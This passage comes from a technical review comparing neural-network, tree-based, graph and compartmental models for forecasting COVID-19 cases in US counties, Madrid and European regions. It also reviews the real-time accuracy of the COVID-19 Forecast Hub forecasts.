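The likely reason is that the LSTM was better at predicting when cases would start to rise or fall. When Lucas and colleagues added up the county forecasts for the whole country, the one-week forecasts from both the LSTM and the ensemble were biased towards no change, too low while cases were rising and too high while they were falling. At four weeks, this bias was still clear in the ensemble but much weaker in the LSTM.

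Using a recurrent network did not guarantee better forecasts than persistence. Facebook's did worse at one, two and three weeks ahead and about the same at four, although it too used data on people's movements.

In the 50 most populous counties, COVID-LSTM had a MAPE of 22%, 29%, 36% and 38% at the four horizons, compared with 20%, 32%, 43% and 43% for the ensemble. MAPE weights these counties equally, so the result was not due only to Los Angeles and a few other very large counties. The percentages do not cover small counties.

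### Window length, fixed inputs and intervals

A longer input window made little difference. The one-week MAE was 90 with six weeks of data, 94 with seven, 87 with ten and 86 with eleven. The seven-week result was slightly worse than persistence. Since the error doesn't fall steadily as the window grows, some of these differences are probably noise, and the one-week advantage over persistence is no bigger than that noise. The advantage at four weeks is much too big to dismiss as noise.

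Lucas and colleagues also built a version that used eight fixed facts about each county: population density, the shares of Black, Hispanic and Indigenous residents, the share aged over 65, the share of rural land, median household income and Donald Trump's share of the 2016 vote. The one-week MAE was 88 with these facts and 87 without them.

This is a little surprising, because a pooled model uses one rule for every county, and facts like these should help it tell counties apart. Ten weeks of cases and movement may already do that. If crowding makes the virus spread faster in a county, its recent cases will reflect it. But the team tested the fixed inputs only one week ahead, where recent cases are most informative, so they may still be useful further ahead.

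The model can also produce ranges. Lucas and colleagues plotted 95% intervals for one-week forecasts in six counties, and most of the true values fell inside. The interval for Los Angeles County missed in mid-January, when reported cases dropped by about 40% in a week, probably because the previous week had included late reports from the New Year holiday. They attribute such misses to the data rather than the model. That explanation is reasonable, but people who rely on the interval need it to allow for reporting errors too. They don't report the coverage over all counties or a weighted interval score.

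### Whether the comparison was fair

Two of the rival models covered only some of the counties, and each model's errors are averaged over the counties it covered. The University of Massachusetts model forecast 485 to 490 counties and Carnegie Mellon's forecast 199. These were mostly large, so the MAEs in the last two rows of the table, five and nine times that of COVID-LSTM, mainly reflect larger case counts. The two models were still mediocre, with one-week MAPEs of 25% and 24% in the 50 most populous counties, close to the 23% of persistence.

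The more serious problem is that Lucas and colleagues tested COVID-LSTM on a period that was already over, whereas the rival teams had submitted their forecasts to the hub before anyone knew the outcome. The journal received the manuscript on 31 August 2021, six months after the last week of the test. The code page, the Geospatial Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Lab's *COVID-LSTM*, provides a script that produces a forecast for any Sunday the user enters, with 27 December 2020 as an example.

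The team trained each model only on data from before the forecast date. But they describe a single set of Johns Hopkins data, from April 2020 to February 2021, and mention no archived versions, so the November counts in their model probably included corrections that the other forecasters didn't have in November.

It is hard to estimate how much the revised data helped. Corrections mostly affect the latest few weeks, which matter most for the one-week forecast, where the model lost to the ensemble. Revised data alone is unlikely to explain COVID-LSTM's 27% advantage at four weeks.

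Hindsight about the design could matter more at that horizon. The team could still change the inputs, layers and data cleaning after the winter wave had ended. They set the window length by testing on the training data, which is good practice, but people who already know the shape of the curve may unintentionally choose a model that suits it. The *condLSTM-Q* team guarded against this by freezing their design in advance.

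The test also provides less evidence than its size suggests. Seventeen weeks and 3,100 counties make about 53,000 forecasts per horizon, but most counties rose and fell in the same wave. A model that tended to predict a decline in January would have been right in nearly every county, yet it might have failed in almost all of them the next summer.

Lucas and colleagues describe COVID-LSTM as the first model to beat the ensemble on average at any horizon. Their test is good evidence that an LSTM could make county forecasts about as well as the best available methods, and better than persistence at horizons of two weeks or more. It is much weaker evidence that the model would have beaten the ensemble in live use.

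### Two tests of movement data

Lucas and colleagues did not report results without the Facebook inputs, so it's unclear from their study how much those inputs contributed. Two other teams each trained LSTMs on counties with and without data on people's movements, and the two teams got opposite results.

In *Spatio-temporal prediction of the COVID-19 pandemic in US counties*, Nikparvar, Rahman and colleagues (2021) trained one network on the counties of the 48 contiguous states. They used 33 weeks of data, from 26 January to 12 September 2020, and kept the last four weeks for testing. The inputs were new cases, deaths and foot traffic. The foot traffic data came from a company that records visits by about 18 million devices to the outlets of 5,500 national brands. The network had two LSTM layers of 128 units and an input window of three weeks. It predicted all three series one week ahead,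 then fed those predictions back in to forecast up to four weeks ahead.

By the usual formula, this network has about 203,000 weights. The 29 weeks before the test provide 26 examples per county, or about 81,000 in total. Each training run used 70% of them, so the network had between three and four weights for every training example. Many of the examples were also nearly useless, because very few counties had any cases in the first weeks of 2020.

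Adding foot traffic cut the LSTM's root mean squared error for new cases by about a quarter, from 224 to 170, close to the hub ensemble's 160. For deaths it raised the error slightly, from 3.4 to 4.1. Nikparvar and colleagues suggest that the three-week window was too short for deaths, which follow cases after a further delay.

They also trained the network on random samples of 1% to 100% of the counties. Accuracy improved with more counties, but only slowly after about 10%, as one would expect if counties in the same wave provide overlapping information. A forecaster could therefore have built a reasonable model with usable data from only a few hundred counties.

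Nikparvar and colleagues think that one network like theirs might replace the ensemble. A single four-week test is too little evidence for this, as they partly concede by calling for tests in other periods. They also did not compare their network with persistence, which may have done well in late summer 2020, when national cases were changing fairly slowly.

In *The forecast of COVID-19 spread risk at the county level*, Hssayeni, Chala and colleagues (2021) forecast each county's total new cases over the next two weeks. They used only the 531 counties with at least 150 people per square mile. Their LSTM had one layer of 128 units, and its inputs included cases, deaths, population density, age groups and requests for driving directions in Apple Maps. They trained it on data up to the end of July 2020, tested it from August to 22 January 2021 and updated it every week.

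The driving data did not improve the forecasts in the test, where the MAE was 605 cases with it and 597 without. On the training data, however, it had raised the correlation between forecasts and outcomes from 0.68 to 0.78. Hssayeni and colleagues suggest that movement mattered more early in the pandemic, before people wore masks and learned other ways to avoid infection. These precautions would have made the same trip to a shop less risky by the winter.

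That could also explain the disagreement with Nikparvar and colleagues, whose test ended in September. The data also differed: a visit to a shop is closer to an actual contact than a request for directions. Neither study justifies assuming that movement data helped COVID-LSTM in the winter of 2020–21.

The LSTM had an MAE of 605, compared with 884 for gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees. Again, there is no persistence baseline. Errors on the validation data were much lower, at 146 for the LSTM and 184 for the trees, because that data ended in July, before case counts reached their winter levels.

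### Training on clusters of similar counties

Wang and colleagues trained networks on groups of counties, a compromise between one network per county and one network for all of them. They grouped the counties in four ways. The simplest was by state, since counties in the same state shared a government and its policies. The other three grouped counties with similar curves of new cases, after rescaling each curve so that only its pattern counted. One used k-means, a standard method that compares curves week by week, and another used a variant of k-means for time series. The last used k-shape, which can shift curves in time to find the best match, so it can group a county that peaked in April with one that peaked in July.

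That may be why k-shape did best at three and four weeks, while grouping by state did best at one and two. Counties in the same state are probably going through the same thing this week, while a county that had its wave earlier can show what may happen in a month. Nikparvar and colleagues give this use of earlier waves as a reason for pooling all counties. The two k-means methods did worse than training a separate network for each county.

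The next table gives the root mean squared error for counties, averaged over the versions of each type of model.

| Method | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence baseline | 37 | 48 | 60 | 71 |
| Compartmental model | 65 | 75 | 82 | 96 |
| LSTMs | 60 | 79 | 97 | 111 |
| Recurrent networks with case counts only | 56 | 77 | 97 | 112 |
| Recurrent networks with several inputs | 50 | 68 | 85 | 99 |
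| Networks trained on clusters | 72 | 91 | 103 | 117 |
| Networks with convolutional or graph layers | 114 | 138 | 147 | 149 |
| All recurrent networks combined | 46 | 49 | 59 | 62 |

Adding deaths and growth rates to the case counts reduced the error by 11–12% at every horizon. The networks also differed in method, because those with several inputs had a separate model for each horizon and those with case counts alone used the iterative method. But the two methods are the same at one week, and the error was already about 11% lower there, so the extra inputs probably explain the improvement.

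The more elaborate networks performed poorly. One of them, cola-GNN, is a graph neural network designed for influenza that learns how strongly each place influences the others. Wang and colleagues left it out of the county results because its forecasts were not reasonable. The related designs that remained had two to three times the error of persistence. The team attributes this to overfitting, since these models grow more complex as the number of places increases and there were only 25 weeks of data.

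This was a hard test for graph networks. The team set the window to three weeks but otherwise kept the settings that cola-GNN's developers had published for influenza, and with so few weeks of data even simple networks did poorly. Links between counties are evidently hard to learn from a few months of data, but they may still be important. COVID-LSTM did not have to learn the links, because its developers calculated them in advance from Facebook friendships.

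Only the last row of the table, in which a small extra network combines the forecasts from all the other rows, ever beats persistence. It does so slightly at three weeks and by 13% at four. Even these gains call for caution, because to combine the forecasts for one week, the extra network learned from the other weeks in the same county, apparently including later ones that a real-time forecaster would not have had.

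Wang and colleagues found that neural networks did best in counties where cases rose and fell sharply from week to week. They conclude more broadly that neural networks generalise well for small areas compared with persistence and compartmental models. Their averages don't support this, and it is true mainly of those counties.

Unlike the earlier networks, COVID-LSTM beat persistence, but the studies differ in too many ways to say why. COVID-LSTM had at least 30 weeks of data, compared with 11 to 24 in the earlier studies. It also used a longer window, more inputs, and ten networks trained on all counties together.

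*Fine-Grained Forecasting of COVID-19 Trends at the County Level* later combined shared and local training. Its model, FIGI-Net, uses an LSTM trained on general patterns of infection, whose weights become the starting point for local models. The local models can then differ without each having to learn everything from a few examples.

### Health centres and districts in Madrid

The smallest areas in any of these studies are those served by health centres. *Deep Spatiotemporal Model for COVID-19 Forecasting* (Muñoz-Organero and Queipo-Álvarez, 2022) used weekly cases from 286 primary care centres in the Madrid region, from July 2020 to March 2022. The region has about 6.7 million people, so each centre serves roughly 23,500 on average. That is close to the population of the median US county, but in a much smaller area.

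The researchers laid a grid over the region and added up each week's cases in each cell, which gave them one picture per week. The model forecasts one week ahead from five weekly pictures of a patch of 6 × 6 cells. A convolutional layer with 32 small filters detects spatial patterns, and an LSTM of 32 units tracks them over time. Cases in neighbouring areas therefore influence the forecast, even though the model uses no travel data.

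The model did best on the coarsest of the four grids they tried, where each cell held about two health centres rather than one. They tried nothing coarser, so the best size may be larger. The comparison also favours coarse grids, because combining areas cancels out some of the noise and makes the target easier to predict.

The model had a root mean squared error of 1.93, against 19.71 for a plain LSTM and 4.61 for an LSTM with convolutional layers but no map. These figures are hard to believe as they stand. The explained variance, or the share of the ups and downs that the forecasts account for, was 0.998 for the new model and 0.996 for the plain LSTM. The new model therefore left half as much variance unexplained, which should cut the error by a factor of about 1.4, but the reported error is about ten times smaller. Perhaps the plain LSTM was always too high or too low by a similar amount,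 which explained variance ignores, or the errors are on different scales.

Muñoz-Organero and Queipo-Álvarez also chose their test examples at random, so the training data included the weeks just before and after each one. When they withheld the whole third wave instead, the model forecast the decline well but was late in forecasting the rise, which is the part that matters to a hospital that needs to find extra beds.

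In a second study, Muñoz-Organero (2022), in *Space-Distributed Traffic-Enhanced LSTM-Based Machine Learning Model for COVID-19 Incidence Forecasting*, forecast the districts of the city of Madrid and used road traffic to estimate how many people travel between them. The estimate of travel from district $b$ to its neighbour $a$ uses the $N$ urban traffic sensors in $b$ that are closer to $a$ than to any other district:

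$$i_{ab} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} i_s \frac{d_{sb}}{d_{ab}}$$

where $i_s$ is the traffic at sensor $s$, $d_{sb}$ is its distance from the centre of $b$, and $d_{ab}$ is the distance between the two centres. Sensors near the border count for more, because the traffic there is more likely to cross it. With centres 4 km apart, a sensor 1 km from the centre of $b$ that counts 400 cars and one 3 km away that counts 800 give (400 × 0.25 + 800 × 0.75) / 2 = 350.

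The model has one LSTM for the district's own cases and another for the cases and traffic of each neighbour. The baseline is an LSTM that uses only the district's own cases. Muñoz-Organero tested both in three ways. The first figure in the table is the square root of the published mean squared error, which gives the typical error as a share of the gap between a district's lowest and highest weekly counts. The second is the MAPE.

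| Data withheld for testing | With neighbours and traffic | District alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random tenths | 1.9%; 25% | 4.0%; 62% |
| One whole district | 3.0%; 31% | 7.3%; 70% |
| The whole fifth wave | 4.4%; 36% | 6.8%; 68% |

The new model's typical error more than doubles when it forecasts a wave left out of its training data. Even that test is easier than real forecasting, because the training data include the sixth wave, which came after the one being forecast. The model has a lower error than its baseline in every test, but the baseline uses neither the neighbours' cases nor the traffic, so the gain may have nothing to do with traffic. The baseline also looks weak. Its MAPE of more than 60% one week ahead is poor for city districts, and Muñoz-Organero does not report the error of a persistence forecast.

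### How little the scores reveal about small counties

The studies of US cases score their models mainly by average error in cases, which is a weakness for questions of scale because large counties dominate the average. The 50 most populous counties, fewer than 2% of the total, have about 30% of the US population. At the national case rate of December 2020, COVID-LSTM's 22% error in those counties would contribute roughly 30 cases to its average error of 87, or about a third. At the same rate, the median county would have had about 110 cases a week. The model's error there was surely much smaller than 87, but the average doesn't show whether it was 10 or 50.

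The other results are only suggestive. Hssayeni and colleagues excluded thinly populated counties. In most of the remaining counties, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes was about 0.8, but it was still lower in those with fewer than 2,000 cases in the whole test period. Doe and colleagues had their worst results in small places.

Wang and colleagues made a more informative comparison by counting the counties in which each method performed best. Simple autoregressive models were best in more counties than neural networks. Lucas and colleagues published their raw results, so anyone could make the same count for COVID-LSTM.

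## Other methods tried on small areas

COVID-LSTM had more data and richer inputs than most earlier county networks, so its success doesn't prove that an LSTM was the right model for counties. Other researchers forecast small areas with decision trees, graph neural networks, transformers and compartmental models with learned rates. Some also ran an LSTM on the same data.

### Boosted trees against an LSTM

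Two of the three people who developed COVID-LSTM also tested an LSTM on US counties in a separate study, where it did worst of five methods. *Spatiotemporal prediction of COVID-19 cases using inter- and intra-county proxies* (Vahedi, Karimzadeh and Zoraghein, 2021) compares the methods at forecasting new cases one week ahead in 3,103 counties from the previous four weeks of data. Gradient boosting, which did best, builds decision trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.

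| Method | MAE on training data | MAE on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme gradient boosting | 0.311 | 0.319 |
| Stochastic gradient boosting | 0.316 | 0.329 |
| Random forest | 0.342 | 0.333 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.332 | 0.366 |
| LSTM | 1.024 | 1.304 |

The target was the natural logarithm of weekly new cases per 10,000 people, plus one. On this scale, an error of 0.32 means that a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.4, and the LSTM's error of 1.30 means a factor of nearly four.

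Vahedi and colleagues suggest that both neural networks suffered from a shortage of data, since each county had at most 43 weeks. This doesn't explain the LSTM's result very well, because an overfitted network would have had a low error on its training data, and this one did badly there too. The national case rate rose from about 1.9 on the logarithmic scale in June 2020 to 3.8 in December, so a model that always predicted the midpoint would have missed by about 0.9 in those two months. The LSTM did no better, even on its training data. The counties together also supplied up to 133,000 examples, more than COVID-LSTM had. The most likely explanation is a problem with the training or the settings.

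The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because COVID-LSTM used ten weeks of history instead of four and took the median of ten networks. The five-way comparison also covered only one-week forecasts, and at that range COVID-LSTM barely beat persistence.

Vahedi and colleagues then tested the boosted trees at all four horizons, on 14 forecast dates from 25 October 2020 to 24 January 2021. One version used Facebook data and the other phone locations from the company SafeGraph. The table shows how much lower each model's error was than persistence's. COVID-LSTM's figures were calculated from the errors that Lucas and colleagues reported.

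| Model | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees with Facebook data | −4% | 6% | 13% | 19% |
| Trees with phone locations | −7% | 4% | 14% | 20% |
| COVID-LSTM | 4% | 21% | 33% | 38% |

The comparison is rough, because the figures for the trees are averages of the percentages on each date, which gives full weight to 3 January, when late holiday reports made the one-week forecasts 50% worse than persistence. Still, COVID-LSTM's lead is large, and the two models used much the same Facebook data. The two studies must have scored their forecasts differently, because the trees had a lower one-week MAE than COVID-LSTM (64 cases against 87) even though the trees did worse than persistence and COVID-LSTM did better over nearly the same period.

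### What the mobility data added

The trees used information about cases in connected counties, which an LSTM trained on one series lacks. The Facebook version used Social Proximity to Cases, as COVID-LSTM did. The SafeGraph version used the same formula with trips between counties in place of friendships, recalculated every day.

To measure the benefit, Vahedi and colleagues also trained trees without either source. The one-week MAE was 69.6 without them, 64.3 with the Facebook data and 64.9 with the phone data, an improvement of 7–8%. Adding two more measures of movement from SafeGraph raised the error to 66.3. The friendship data didn't change during the study, but they were at least as useful as daily records of travel for forecasting one week ahead.

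The method depends on data that companies can withdraw. SafeGraph stopped publishing the dataset in April 2021, less than three months after the last forecast date. A desktop machine took only about 13 minutes to train the trees for one horizon.

Better inputs did not correct for irregular reporting. In the forecasts of 1 November, the Facebook version predicted too few cases across Georgia, and a week later it predicted too many. The errors followed the state border almost exactly, which suggests that they came from the state's testing or reporting rather than from the spread of the virus.

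In the forecasts of 8 November, the tree-based models had a lower median error per person than persistence in mostly rural counties two to four weeks ahead. But their errors varied more from county to county, so a rural health department could have had less confidence in any one forecast.

### How a graph neural network uses travel

COVID-LSTM and the trees received cases elsewhere as a single precomputed number, whereas a graph neural network learns how to use the cases in each connected place. Its nodes are the places, and each node starts with a list of numbers, such as case counts from the last few days. Its edges link the places, and researchers can weight each edge by how many people travel along it.

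The network combines the lists by message passing. One round is

$$H^{(l+1)} = f\left(\tilde{A}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l+1)}\right)$$

where each row of $H^{(l)}$ is the list for one place after $l$ rounds, $\tilde{A}$ holds the travel weights, $W^{(l+1)}$ holds weights set in training, and $f$ is a simple function that usually replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose that 80% of the movement into and within region A is internal, 15% comes from B and 5% from C. Over three days, A reports 10, 12 and 14 cases, B reports 100, 120 and 160, and C reports 0, 0 and 20. Multiplying by $\tilde{A}$ replaces A's first count with 0.8 × 10 + 0.15 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 = 23, and the next two with 27.6 and 36.2. A's own cases are rising slowly, but its new list reflects the faster growth in B. The trained weights then turn this list into features for the forecast. After a second round, A's list also includes information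 from places linked to B but not to A.

Social Proximity to Cases amounts to one round of message passing with fixed weights and no learned parameters. The graph network is more flexible, but it requires data on travel between every pair of places, ideally for every day.

### A test on large US counties

Kapoor, Ben and colleagues (2020), in *Examining COVID-19 Forecasting using Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Networks*, built a graph neural network at Google. Each county had one node for each of 100 days. Each node was linked to the same county's nodes for the previous seven days and to other counties' nodes for the same day. They weighted the links between counties using Google's records of phone movements. The network produced its forecast through two rounds of message passing, each limited to the 32 strongest links.

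They trained on data from March and April 2020 and forecast one day ahead through May. The table gives the root mean squared error of the logarithm of daily new cases.

| Model | Without mobility data | With mobility data |
|---|---|---|
| Same number as yesterday | 0.970 | – |
| ARIMA | 0.922 | 0.962 |
| LSTM | 0.917 | 0.916 |
| Recurrent encoder-decoder | 0.847 | 0.863 |
| Graph network | – | 0.798 |

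The graph network's error was 13% lower than the LSTM's and 6% lower than the best rival's. But an error of 0.8 means its forecasts for just one day ahead were typically off by a factor of about 2.2. The correlation of 0.998 in the paper's abstract is for the predicted caseload, which includes the cases already known the day before. For daily new cases, the correlation was 0.22.

Kapoor and colleagues scored only the 20 most populous counties, so their test doesn't show how well the models forecast for small ones. It is also unclear whether the graph network's advantage came from the travel links or from some other part of its design, because they tested no version of it without mobility data. Adding that data made almost no difference to the LSTM and slightly raised the encoder-decoder's error.

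Real travel data may be one reason why this graph network did better than those in the county tests by Wang, Adiga and colleagues.

Researchers can also combine LSTMs with graph methods. *Deep diffusion-based forecasting of COVID-19 by incorporating network-level mobility information* (2021) describes an LSTM for US counties that has graph operations built into it and uses SafeGraph's counts of daily visits.

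### Borrowing from countries with earlier outbreaks

A graph network still needs past data to train on. In *Transfer Graph Neural Networks for Pandemic Forecasting*, Panagopoulos, Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis (2020) tried using data from other countries. They forecast daily cases during the first wave in 105 regions of Italy, 129 of England, 81 of France and 35 of Spain, using Facebook data on movement between regions. They made the first forecasts after only 14 days of local data.

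Their method, model-agnostic meta-learning, searches for starting weights that a network can adapt quickly. A practice task might be to train on the first 30 days in Italy and forecast five days ahead. The procedure adjusts the weights on the training days, measures the forecast error, and shifts the starting weights in the direction that would have reduced it. After many such tasks from three countries, the network starts from the resulting weights and trains on the fourth country as usual. Pretrained time-series models later took the idea of learning from other series much further.

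The table gives the average error in cases per region per day, for forecasts up to 14 days ahead.

| Method | England | France | Italy | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of recent days | 8.5 | 7.2 | 19.5 | 42.8 |
| LSTM on a region's own cases | 9.1 | 7.9 | 23.1 | 47.3 |
| Graph network | 8.1 | 6.9 | 17.9 | 44.3 |
| Graph network with an LSTM | 7.0 | 7.4 | 17.3 | 35.3 |
| Graph network, countries' data simply combined | 13.5 | 12.3 | 24.9 | 59.7 |
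| Graph network with transfer | 6.8 | 6.1 | 16.7 | 34.7 |

The LSTM that used only a region's own cases was less accurate than a simple average in every country, for shorter forecasts as well. An LSTM that took the graph network's output as its input did much better in three of the four countries, so the first LSTM's main weakness was probably its input.

Training the graph network on the countries' combined data made its forecasts much worse. The pandemic reached the countries at different times and their testing differed, so the same weights did not suit every country. Transfer, which adapted shared starting weights to each country, improved the forecasts.

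The result for transfer is probably better than a forecaster could have achieved at the time. The series for England, France and Spain all begin between 10 and 13 March 2020, and the practice tasks appear to cover each country's whole series, to 12 May. A forecaster in England in late March could not have trained on French cases from May. Italy's outbreak came about two weeks earlier, so it gave the other countries only that much warning.

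Small areas remained difficult to forecast. Panagopoulos and colleagues left out 17 regions with fewer than ten cases in total, and among the rest the percentage errors were highest where cases were fewest. They argue that predicting 20 cases when there are 10 does little harm in practice. That is reasonable for planning hospital beds, but less so for spotting an outbreak early.

### A compartmental model with learned rates

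Compartmental models can also cope with a short history, but their rates are often fixed while people's behaviour changes. In *Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting* (2020), Arık, Li and colleagues at Google built a hybrid that kept the equations but learned the rates from data. They added compartments for undocumented infections and for patients in hospital, in intensive care and on ventilators.

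For place $i$ on day $t$, each rate is

$$v_i[t] = v_L + (v_U - v_L)\,\sigma\left(c + b_i + \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x}_i[t]\right)$$

where $v_L$ and $v_U$ are the lowest and highest values allowed and $\mathbf{x}_i[t]$ lists inputs such as mobility and population density. The weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $c$ are the same everywhere, while $b_i$ is an adjustment for each place.

For example, an infection rate limited to between 0 and 1 could have $c$ = −1, $b_i$ = 0.2 and a weight of 1.5 on a mobility index. If the index is 0.6, the terms sum to 0.1 and the rate is 0.52. If a lockdown cuts the index to 0.2, the sum falls to −0.5 and the rate to 0.38. A penalty on large values of $b_i$ pushes the model to explain differences between places through the shared inputs, so a county with few deaths can benefit from what the model learns elsewhere.

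In two-week forecasts of deaths in all US counties, the hybrid model's mean absolute error was between 1.4 and 1.8, roughly half that of a model from Berkeley. For states, its average error over seven dates in May and June 2020 was 38.4, slightly higher than the 37.8 of YYG, a simpler compartmental model with fixed rates.

The way Arık and colleagues trained the hybrid mattered more than its extra inputs. They used partial teacher forcing, which starts each simulated day from a mixture of the true counts and the model's own output. With only the true counts, training never corrects the errors that build up over a real forecast, and with only the model's output, early mistakes can overwhelm the rest. Without partial teacher forcing, the error for states rose from about 30 deaths to between 800 and 1,900.

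Arık, Shor and colleagues (2021), in *A prospective evaluation of AI-augmented epidemiology to forecast COVID-19*, tested a later version developed with researchers at Harvard and Keio University in Tokyo. Partial teacher forcing improved the MAPE for cumulative deaths by 35%. Two other changes produced gains too small to distinguish from zero. Learning the rates from inputs improved the MAPE for cumulative deaths by 1.6% (±2.9 points), and sharing information between places improved the MAPE for cases by 0.7% (±0.8 points).

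This version forecast deaths well but cases less well. The team had given deaths more weight in training because they considered case counts unreliable, which helps explain why the model did worse than persistence on county cases in the test by Lucas and colleagues. *One-Year Lesson*, a study of case forecasts in Japan, describes large overestimates for Tokyo, Aichi and Osaka, and forecasts that switched between rising and falling within a day or two.

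The hybrid's equations compensate for a short history, but the model needs many kinds of data, and fewer of them are available for smaller areas. Only the state version used weather, symptom searches, government restrictions and total tests, and in 2020 the team had no county figures for intensive care or ventilators.

### Transformers and invented epidemics

Fong and Yeung (2023), in *Deep COVID-19 Forecasting for Multiple States with Data Augmentation*, used disease equations to create extra data. Their network has a GRU that summarises each state's history and a transformer that uses the other states' histories in each state's forecast. It needs no travel data. Its only inputs are new and cumulative cases and deaths, because these gave the best results.

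Forecasters usually set aside the latest weeks to check a network during training, so the network can't learn from the most relevant data. For the 16 German states, Fong and Yeung checked it on synthetic data instead. They fitted a compartmental model to the last 15 to 28 days in each state, drew random rates close to the fitted ones, and projected new curves two weeks forward. They could then train the network on all the real data. The US version, which forecast deaths, used no synthetic data. DEFSI had already trained an LSTM on simulated influenza data, but it required a synthetic population, while Fong and Yeung's German method requires only case and death counts.

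They tried the same data on two other networks, with these results for German cases from June 2021 to January 2022:

| Network | MAE, real data only | MAE, synthetic checks | Interval score, real data only | Interval score, synthetic checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU and transformer | 3,726 | 3,350 | 2,836 | 2,902 |
| Graph network designed for traffic | 3,447 | 3,299 | 2,771 | 2,633 |
| LSTM | 3,412 | 3,337 | 2,670 | 3,139 |

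With real data only, the plain LSTM was best on both measures. Synthetic data reduced all three networks' average errors but made the LSTM's weighted interval score 18% worse. Fong and Yeung noticed that forecast ranges often narrowed when cases were changing fastest, which is when they should widen. They suspect that the synthetic curves were too smooth.

German states have hundreds of thousands to millions of people, so this is weak evidence about counties. Islam, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting County Level COVID-19 Infection and Feature Sensitivity*, applied a transformer containing an LSTM layer to 3,142 US counties. It forecast 15 days from the previous 13, with an MAE for daily cases of 37.4, compared with 48.5 for persistence. Persistence is a weak baseline for unsmoothed daily counts because it can repeat a low Sunday count for all 15 days. The transformer gave extra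 weight to the same day of the previous week, which a five-day window would have left out. Training took about 30 hours.

### Architecture or inputs

Most of these studies changed the network and its inputs together. Changing only the inputs improved the boosted trees by only 7–8% and Kapoor and colleagues' LSTM by almost nothing. *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* describes a similar test on a simple autoregressive model that was already competitive with the best models in official use. Adding insurance claims, symptom surveys and Google searches improved the model's forecasts further, mostly in quiet periods.

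Changing only the network made a difference of similar size. In Germany, the worst of the three networks had an average error 9% higher than the best, and the gap shrank to 2% with synthetic checks. Differences in training often had much larger effects, as with partial teacher forcing, or with the boosted-tree study's LSTM and COVID-LSTM.

An LSTM was therefore a reasonable choice for small areas if it was trained carefully on data from many places. Some of COVID-LSTM's developers have since used the design to forecast daily hospital admissions in US states (Wang, Ngo and colleagues, 2026, *Integrating spatiotemporal features in LSTM for spatially informed COVID-19 hospitalization forecasting*). The evidence is much less favourable to an LSTM trained only on one small area's cases. In Panagopoulos and colleagues' test, such a model did worse than an average of the last few days.

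## What forecasts made in real time showed

Most of the county tests used past data, but teams in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub submitted forecasts every week, before anyone knew the outcome. The hub's archive is therefore a better record of how well people could forecast cases during the pandemic. It also shows that few teams relied on LSTMs.

### The rules of the hub

The CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the hub in April 2020. It collected only forecasts of deaths at first and added forecasts of weekly new cases in July. Teams could forecast cases for the whole country, for states and territories, and for 3,142 counties.

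Each case forecast consisted of seven quantiles, from 2.5% to 97.5%. The outcome should have a 90% chance of being at or below the 90% quantile, for example. The middle quantile is the median, and the other six form three intervals that should contain the outcome 50%, 80% and 95% of the time.

The hub's organisers built an ensemble by taking the median of all the submissions at each quantile. If five teams put the 97.5% quantile for a county at 150, 180, 230, 300 and 900 cases, the ensemble's value is 230. The average would be 352 because of the one extreme forecast. But the median doesn't correct an error that most teams share, so if most of their ranges are too narrow, the ensemble's will be too.

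The hub also ran a persistence baseline whose ranges depended on how much counts had changed in the past. If those ranges were wide enough, the baseline could score fairly well even when cases were changing.

Teams often skipped weeks, which makes simple averages misleading. Suppose a model has an average weighted interval score of 50 but submitted only in quiet weeks, while the baseline averages 100 over the whole period and 40 in those quiet weeks. The model seems twice as good as the baseline, but it was 25% worse in the weeks they shared. The relative score avoids this by comparing each pair of models only on the forecasts that both made. For model $m$ among $M$ models,

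$$\theta_m = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{M} \frac{\overline{WIS}_{m}}{\overline{WIS}_{k}}\right)^{1/M} \qquad\qquad \text{relative WIS}_m = \frac{\theta_m}{\theta_{\text{baseline}}}$$

where each ratio uses only the forecasts that $m$ and $k$ have in common. A value below 1 means that the model did better than the baseline.

### Nearly ten million case forecasts

The fullest evaluation of the case forecasts is by Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*. They started with 15 million forecasts, made by 67 teams between July 2020 and December 2021, and kept 9.7 million from 24 teams that had forecast one to four weeks ahead for most places in at least half of the weeks. Of the forecasts they kept, 97% were for counties, although the abstract calls them "state-level".

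| Area | Sets of forecasts that qualified | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 22 | 5,136 |
| States, territories and Washington, DC | 23 | 280,132 |
| Counties | 15 | 9,415,460 |

Only seven of 22 models had a better relative score than the baseline for states, compared with 11 for the whole country. These counts are hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that most forecasts outperformed the baseline, and the paper's discussion says that few models did.

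*Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* (Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues, 2024) compared the national forecasts by mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) and found that about two-thirds of the models did worse at four weeks than assuming no change. The typical MAPE was just under 25% at one week and about 50% at four. The model with the lowest error, 5%, had submitted forecasts only for a short period in which cases never changed direction, so ranking models that forecast different weeks can be misleading.

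The forecast intervals were also too narrow. Of the models Lopez and colleagues evaluated, only LNQ-ens1 had 95% intervals that contained the outcome at least 90% of the time for every size of area. The worst model's 95% intervals contained it only 23% of the time. No model's 50% intervals contained the outcome more than 36% of the time for any size of area. Coverage and scores were worse for forecasts four weeks ahead than for those one week ahead.

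### Failures when cases rose

The forecasts were least reliable while waves were growing, which was when people needed them most. As the winter wave began in November 2020, the ensemble's 95% intervals for states and territories contained the reported case count less than half the time, even one week ahead. Coverage again fell below 50% as the Delta and Omicron waves grew. In the last set of case forecasts the CDC published before it stopped in December 2021, the reported count fell outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon.

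Lopez and colleagues used estimates of the reproduction number to sort each state's weeks into rising, peak, falling and low phases. Most teams forecast too few cases in rising phases and too many in falling ones. Confident forecasts of a rise, in which a team gave it at least a 75% chance, were most common at peaks. Many teams predicted that the recent trend would continue and were late to recognise when it changed.

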